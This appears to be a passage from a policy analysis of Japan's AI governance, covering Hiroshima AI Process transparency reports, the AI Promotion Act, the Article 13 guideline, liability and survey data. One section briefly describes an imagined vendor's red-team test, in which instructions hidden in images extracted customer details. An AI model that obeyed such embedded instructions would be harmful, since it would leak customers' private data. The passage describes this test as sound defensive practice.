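On 30 November, the OECD's public list showed 35 reports for the 2026 round, including ten from France, eight from Japan and seven from the United States. Six of the nine Japanese companies had reported again, and Ubie and Cognisant had reported for the first time. ABEJA, Preferred Networks and SoftBank had not reported again, although all three had promised to. The last reports from Preferred Networks and SoftBank date from April 2025, so both companies were well past the 12-month limit.

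France had no reports in the first round and the most in the second, during its own G7 presidency. This suggests that government encouragement matters a great deal. It may also help explain why Japan, which started the process, has supplied a large share of the reports in both rounds. Even so, eight companies are a tiny part of the Japanese businesses the Guidelines apply to.

### What the reports disclose

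The OECD analysed the first 20 submissions in September 2025. It emphasised in its announcement that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing and the use of AI tools to study how models behave (OECD, 2025). But according to MIC's guide, which draws on the analysis, few organisations reported sharing their risk evaluations with civil society groups, some used no outside bodies to assess risks, and only some had deployed tools for tracing AI-generated content. The answers also varied widely. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, Hersey (2025) attributed this partly to the unstructured form.

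The length of the submissions gives a rough idea of this variation. A table in *HAIP Report Annex* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 pages for ABEJA, 12 for NTT, 18 for Hitachi and 23 for Amazon. A 10-page submission has about a quarter of a page for each item, including the question.

The telecoms company KDDI openly acknowledges several gaps in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It offers no rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, has not put watermarking into operation, and gives the terms of use for its advanced AI systems only to their actual users. According to the report, ELYZA, a subsidiary that develops models, filters offensive material out of its training data and respects websites' instructions not to collect their content.

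KDDI is much vaguer on testing. Asked how it decides that a system is ready to leave development, it describes a checklist that staff fill in at the planning stage and interviews by internal auditors. It also tests systems in an isolated environment before launch, but it does not explain what the tests measure, and it reports no results or red-teaming. Asked about insider threats, it says only that it detects threats through security monitoring.

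KDDI also mistakenly names MEXT, the education ministry, instead of METI as co-author of the Guidelines. The error is harmless, but it remained in the published report, as one would expect when nobody checks the contents. An exaggerated claim about safety tests could have been published the same way.

Participants also found that reporting built up expertise and improved coordination inside their organisations, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*. OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an article on participants' feedback, describes companies that reflected, coordinated and disclosed things in ways they might not have considered otherwise. This is plausible, since no single department can answer questions on copyright, model weights and staff training. But the evidence comes from volunteers, who have some reason to call reporting worthwhile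 after putting work into it.

Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026), who studied the first round for the Brookings Institution, also found that it had value for companies internally and externally, and credited the framework's flexibility with bringing in diverse participants. These benefits don't answer the criticism, because a company can improve its coordination and still publish answers that outsiders can't check. A customer or investor can reasonably use a report as a list of claims to ask about, but not as proof that a system is safe.

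### One answer by the invented vendor

In version 1.0, the OECD asks how an organisation tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development, and gives red-teaming as an example. The vendor could truthfully reply that it "conducts appropriate testing, including red-teaming, before release", but this would tell readers almost nothing about how it tests the system.

MIC suggests describing the methods and who carried them out. The vendor could improve its report by saying that a colleague outside the development team tried to extract customers' details with 100 typed instructions and the same 100 placed in images. It could then say that four of the images succeeded, and that the vendor changed the training data, added a filter and repeated the test. The report should also give the result of the second run and mention that the vendor used no outside testers.

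The OECD publishes answers in full, so the vendor should leave out the prompts, which could help an attacker, and any details from the chats. Under version 2.0, the vendor can tick the boxes that apply and put the figures in a text field. The retailer can then compare the published answer with the test record.

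## What the AI Promotion Act adds to voluntary guidance

No law required the furniture assistant's vendor to run its tests or publish the results, and the AI Promotion Act has not changed that. The Act has no penalties, and most of its articles set tasks for the government rather than for companies. It does give official guidance a legal basis and businesses a duty to cooperate, though people disagree about how strong that duty is.

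In *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, the law firm White & Case describes the Act as a "fundamental law", which in Japan means a statute that sets basic policies and broad rules. Under Article 10, the government is to take any legislative and financial measures it needs, so more specific statutes can follow.

### The articles that affect companies

Article 7 covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, or who uses AI in a business, which includes all three roles in the Guidelines. In the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these businesses are to endeavour to become more efficient by using AI actively. They also "must cooperate with the measures implemented by the national government" and by local governments.

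Under Article 13 the government is to establish guidelines "in accordance with the purport of the international norms". Parliament did not name the norms, so the government can choose which ones to follow. The word "purport" also allows a guideline to follow the general sense of a G7 text without adopting its details.

Under Article 16, the government is to collect information on AI, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed citizens' rights, and consider countermeasures. It then gives companies and others guidance and advice, provides information or takes "other necessary measures". The article gives it no power to search offices, demand documents or ban a product. Under Article 25, the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the Prime Minister and all other ministers, may ask private parties to cooperate when it finds this particularly necessary, but there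 is no penalty for refusing.

Suppose the furniture assistant had leaked customers' details after its release. Officials could study the leak, ask the vendor how it had trained and tested the model, and advise it to make changes. Any sanction would have to come from another law, such as the personal information law.

### The dispute over Article 7

In answers to parliament, the government explained Article 7 as a duty of effort, meaning that a business must try to cooperate. Hirano Susumu, a Chuo University professor who chairs MIC's expert group on AI governance, questioned this at a joint meeting of MIC's panels on 12 March 2026. According to the minutes, MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026), Hirano pointed out that the neighbouring articles say research bodies and citizens are to "endeavor to cooperate", whereas Article 7 says businesses "must cooperate", which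 in Hirano's view is clearly a heavier responsibility. The government itself had explained the different wording by the important role businesses play.

Hirano's argument fits the text better, because lawmakers who use two different wordings within three articles presumably mean two different things. But the difference has little practical effect as long as the measures are voluntary, because it is hard to breach a duty to cooperate with a request for voluntary effort.

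The difference could matter more if officials asked a single company a specific question under Article 16. On Hirano's reading, a flat refusal to answer would probably break the law, though the company would not be fined. On the government's reading, a company that seriously considered the request and then declined might have done enough.

### What the Article 13 guideline takes from Hiroshima

The government used its power under Article 13 within four months of the Act's full entry into force, when the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters adopted its *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) on 19 December 2025. The guideline is meant to encourage voluntary efforts by businesses, public bodies and citizens.

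Its structure draws mostly on domestic sources. The headquarters bases it on the Social Principles of 2019 and lists ten main elements that closely match the ten common guiding principles in the Guidelines. The opening section mentions the Hiroshima AI Process, but mainly as a diplomatic achievement that Japan can build on.

The Hiroshima texts appear further down, in a mild recommendation that companies developing and providing AI use international norms, international standards and domestic guidelines. A footnote gives the Code of Conduct and the 12 Guiding Principles for all AI actors as examples of such norms. Another footnote presents the reporting framework, together with the international standard for AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42001), as a possible way to manage risks and meet social responsibilities. The headquarters expects companies that disclose such work to become more valuable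 and competitive.

| Link in the chain | What connects it to the Hiroshima texts | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 of the Act | Guidelines are to follow the purport of international norms, which the article does not name | Statutory task for the government |
| Article 13 guideline, main text | Developers and providers should use international norms | Voluntary |
| Article 13 guideline, footnotes | The Code and the 12 principles as examples; the reporting framework as an option | Voluntary |
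| Article 13 guideline, section on government | Ministries are to revise other domestic guidelines to fit its intent | Instruction within the government |
| The Guidelines, version 1.2 | Full text of the 12 principles and the Code | Voluntary: "should" for the principles, "desirable" for the Code |

The middle of this chain is its weakest part, because a company that skips the footnotes would not learn that the Code exists. The headquarters does not name the Guidelines either. It refers in a footnote to a list of domestic guidelines on the Cabinet Office's website, and MIC's briefing for the March meeting indicates that this reference includes the Guidelines.

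The Guidelines already drew on the Hiroshima texts before parliament passed the Act, but the Act gave the Guidelines a place in a legal structure. At the March meeting, the head of MIC's Global Strategy Bureau said that this had increased their weight as rules.

The instruction to revise other guidelines could bring them closer to the Hiroshima principles or move them further away. Three months later, the ministries softened their wording on the Code. This brought the wording closer to the footnote, which mentions the Code only as an example, though the ministries may not have intended this.

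The guideline partly resembles the Code. The headquarters considers it desirable to combine internal tests with independent external ones, including red-teaming, and wants companies to develop watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content. The guideline leaves out the Code's more specific points on weapons, self-copying models and the protection of model weights, but its provisions on data are stricter. A company asked to disclose training data should respond as far as possible, and should at least discuss the request sincerely if the data are a trade secret. Developers and providers whose AI has a large social impact should also look for ways to return benefits to intellectual property owners.

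The headquarters also extends the guideline to overseas businesses, again in a footnote, so it covers a foreign developer whose model runs inside Japanese products. Including foreign firms was easy because the government cannot fine any company under the Act, Japanese or foreign, but it gives officials a text to cite when they approach a foreign firm.

### How guidance gains force without penalties

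Liability may be the strongest source of pressure. Hirano told the March meeting that businesses worry most about civil liability. Kozuka Soichiro, a law professor at Gakushuin University, said that developers, especially of self-driving cars, also fear criminal liability. Kozuka argued that both kinds of liability basically depend on negligence, so a court would ask which steps the developer took. A developer that followed steps society accepts as proper should not count as negligent. Kozuka thinks the Guidelines' material for developers, and some of that for providers, describes those steps.

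Hirano added that the Civil Code does not define negligence and that the product liability law does not specify the safety a product should ordinarily have. Courts have filled these gaps by looking at the general rules of society, and Hirano expects the steps in the Guidelines to become established as such rules.

This is a plausible account of how soft law could harden, and it fits the forecast by Kitahama Partners. But it is partly circular, because the Guidelines become accepted practice only if enough companies accept them. It also applies better to specific instructions than to vague ones. A developer can show that it kept training records, but will find it harder to prove that its measures were "appropriate". Version 1.2's softer wording on the Code makes it harder for a claimant to argue that a developer was negligent for skipping one of the Code's tests. Hirano said that lawyers have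 to reason by analogy because there are so few precedents.

METI is working on the question separately. Shortly before the March meeting, it released a draft guide for public comment on how to interpret and apply civil liability rules when companies use AI. Ochiai Takafumi, a lawyer on MIC's expert group, argued that risks and countermeasures logically come before liability, and asked that future versions of the Guidelines anticipate the types of case in METI's draft. Fujimoto, the MIC official, promised to consider how to reflect METI's work once it was published.

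Publicity is a second possible source of pressure. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide by practising lawyers, the government may issue guidance under Article 16 to a business that violates its obligations, and may publish the business's name when it considers this necessary. Article 16 does not mention publishing names. The lawyers' reading presumably relies on the phrase "other necessary measures", which is broad enough to allow it but gives no criteria or procedure. The possibility of being named may be enough to deter a company with a well-known brand.

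Contracts could spread the Guidelines from one company to the next, for example if a retailer makes its vendor promise to follow them. There is little sign of this so far. In MIC's *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024), a survey of companies, only one of the 32 respondents that had used the Guidelines had cited them in agreements with outsiders. One provider found it hard work to get customers and developers to do their share, and worried that following the Guidelines might put it at a disadvantage against firms that ignored them. In the following year's survey, some companies said they used the Guidelines when reviewing contracts.

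The government has the most direct leverage as a customer. It is rolling out its own generative AI system, GENAI, to 180,000 employees, and in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) it commits to taking the lead in procuring AI appropriately. A separate guideline covers its purchases of generative AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that under the 2026 version, officials use check sheets to impose testing requirements, with one verification before release and another after a major update of the model. Vendors must comply to win government contracts, but the requirements don't apply to those that sell only to private businesses.

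### The study of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues studied the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that matter to AI policy but have no developer at the technical frontier, including Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the EU. They searched primary legal texts up to 30 July 2026 for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded each provision and whether it was in binding law.

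They found five relevant documents for Japan with 25 such provisions, and Japan was one of only five jurisdictions with more than one provision on every subject. None of Japan's provisions were in binding law, compared with 22 percent across the whole sample. The AI Promotion Act is binding law, but it apparently was not counted, probably because it covers AI in general and does not single out general-purpose models.

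In an interview, an expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of the government screening telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds. The government issued that policy as guidance, and everyone understood which supplier it meant without being told. The researchers conclude that a country without binding rules can still compel companies to comply.

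That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it in Japan is thin. It rests on one interviewee, whom the researchers agreed not to name. They acknowledge that their method records what documents require, not what companies do, so their 25 provisions cannot confirm the expert's account. The telecommunications example also favours the conclusion, because it concerns national security and a few large firms that deal with the government constantly. The Guidelines, by contrast, apply to every business that uses AI, including many that have never had contact with METI or MIC.

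### How many companies use the Guidelines

MIC's surveys suggest that companies do not generally treat guidance as an order, since use of the Guidelines is not close to universal. The latest survey, which ran from 15 October to 7 November 2025, received 120 replies from 112 companies belonging to five trade bodies. According to MIC's fuller results of February 2026, 10 respondents classed their department as an AI developer, 38 as a provider and 66 as a business user. The table compares the results with those of the October 2024 survey.

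| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 80 | 120 |
| Trade bodies surveyed | 3 | 5 |
| Department knows the Guidelines | 79% | 81% |
| Guidelines also shared or used company-wide | 19% | 35% |
| Department has used them in its work on AI governance | 40% | 46% |

The rise from 40 to 46 percent is too small to mean much with samples of this size. The increase in company-wide sharing is larger, but MIC changed the sample between the two surveys. One of the two trade bodies it added was the AI Governance Association, whose members presumably care more about the subject than most.

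The survey probably overstates awareness of the Guidelines. At the March meeting Jitsuzumi Toshiya, an economist at Chuo University, warned that it had gone mainly to the companies the ministries most wanted to reach, all of which should ideally be using the Guidelines. Jitsuzumi wanted MIC to present the figures as a sign that the work was only half done, fearing they would otherwise give a false impression of success. Fujimoto agreed that awareness looked high because MIC had surveyed IT-related trade bodies, and said MIC would consider including other industries next time. Awareness was lower among local governments, which the ministries also surveyed.

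In the 2024 survey, only 29 of the 80 respondents knew the Hiroshima 11 Guiding Principles for developers of advanced AI, and 42 knew no international text at all, even though most of the companies worked in IT. Companies that follow the principles without knowing them by name probably do so through the Guidelines. Only seven of the 80 had used the checklist or worksheet attached to the Guidelines.

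Comments MIC collected in 2025–26 help explain the limited use. People complained about the length, the abstract language and the lack of advice on where a small company should start. One pointed out that nothing compels businesses to comply and proposed rewarding those that do. The ministries' ideas include an award for best practice, which is a much weaker incentive than a preference in public contracts.

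### The review of the Act

The Act requires the government to review how the law is working in light of international trends and social change, and to take any measures it finds necessary. The Act sets no date for this review.

The Cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan under the Act on 23 December 2025. That plan relied on the Article 13 guideline and other guidelines to encourage voluntary efforts. In the second plan, of July 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office says a new version was needed after six months because AI agents had spread rapidly. The government now promises to review "systems and operations, including those under the AI Act", and to fundamentally review laws and guidelines on the development and use of AI. It also mentions recent cases that may have infringed copyright or people's rights to their image or voice, which it is supposed to analyse under Article 16.

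It isn't clear from this whether the rules will become stricter. The stated purpose of the fundamental review is to promote "AI transformation", in which organisations redesign their work around AI, and this could equally mean removing rules or adding them. *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (Jiji Press, 7 July 2026) reported that the government would set up a council to drastically overhaul the legal framework, and linked this to the same aim. But the plan also calls for making the Act effective, and the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed stronger oversight in its 2026 white paper on AI, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation*.

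A 2026 amendment to the law on personal information shows that the government can promote AI and impose enforceable rules at the same time. It lets companies pass personal data to others without the consent of the people concerned if the recipients use the data only for AI development or similar statistical work. Companies that rely on this exemption take on specific obligations and face penalties for violating them. These rules go further than what the AI Promotion Act requires of developers.
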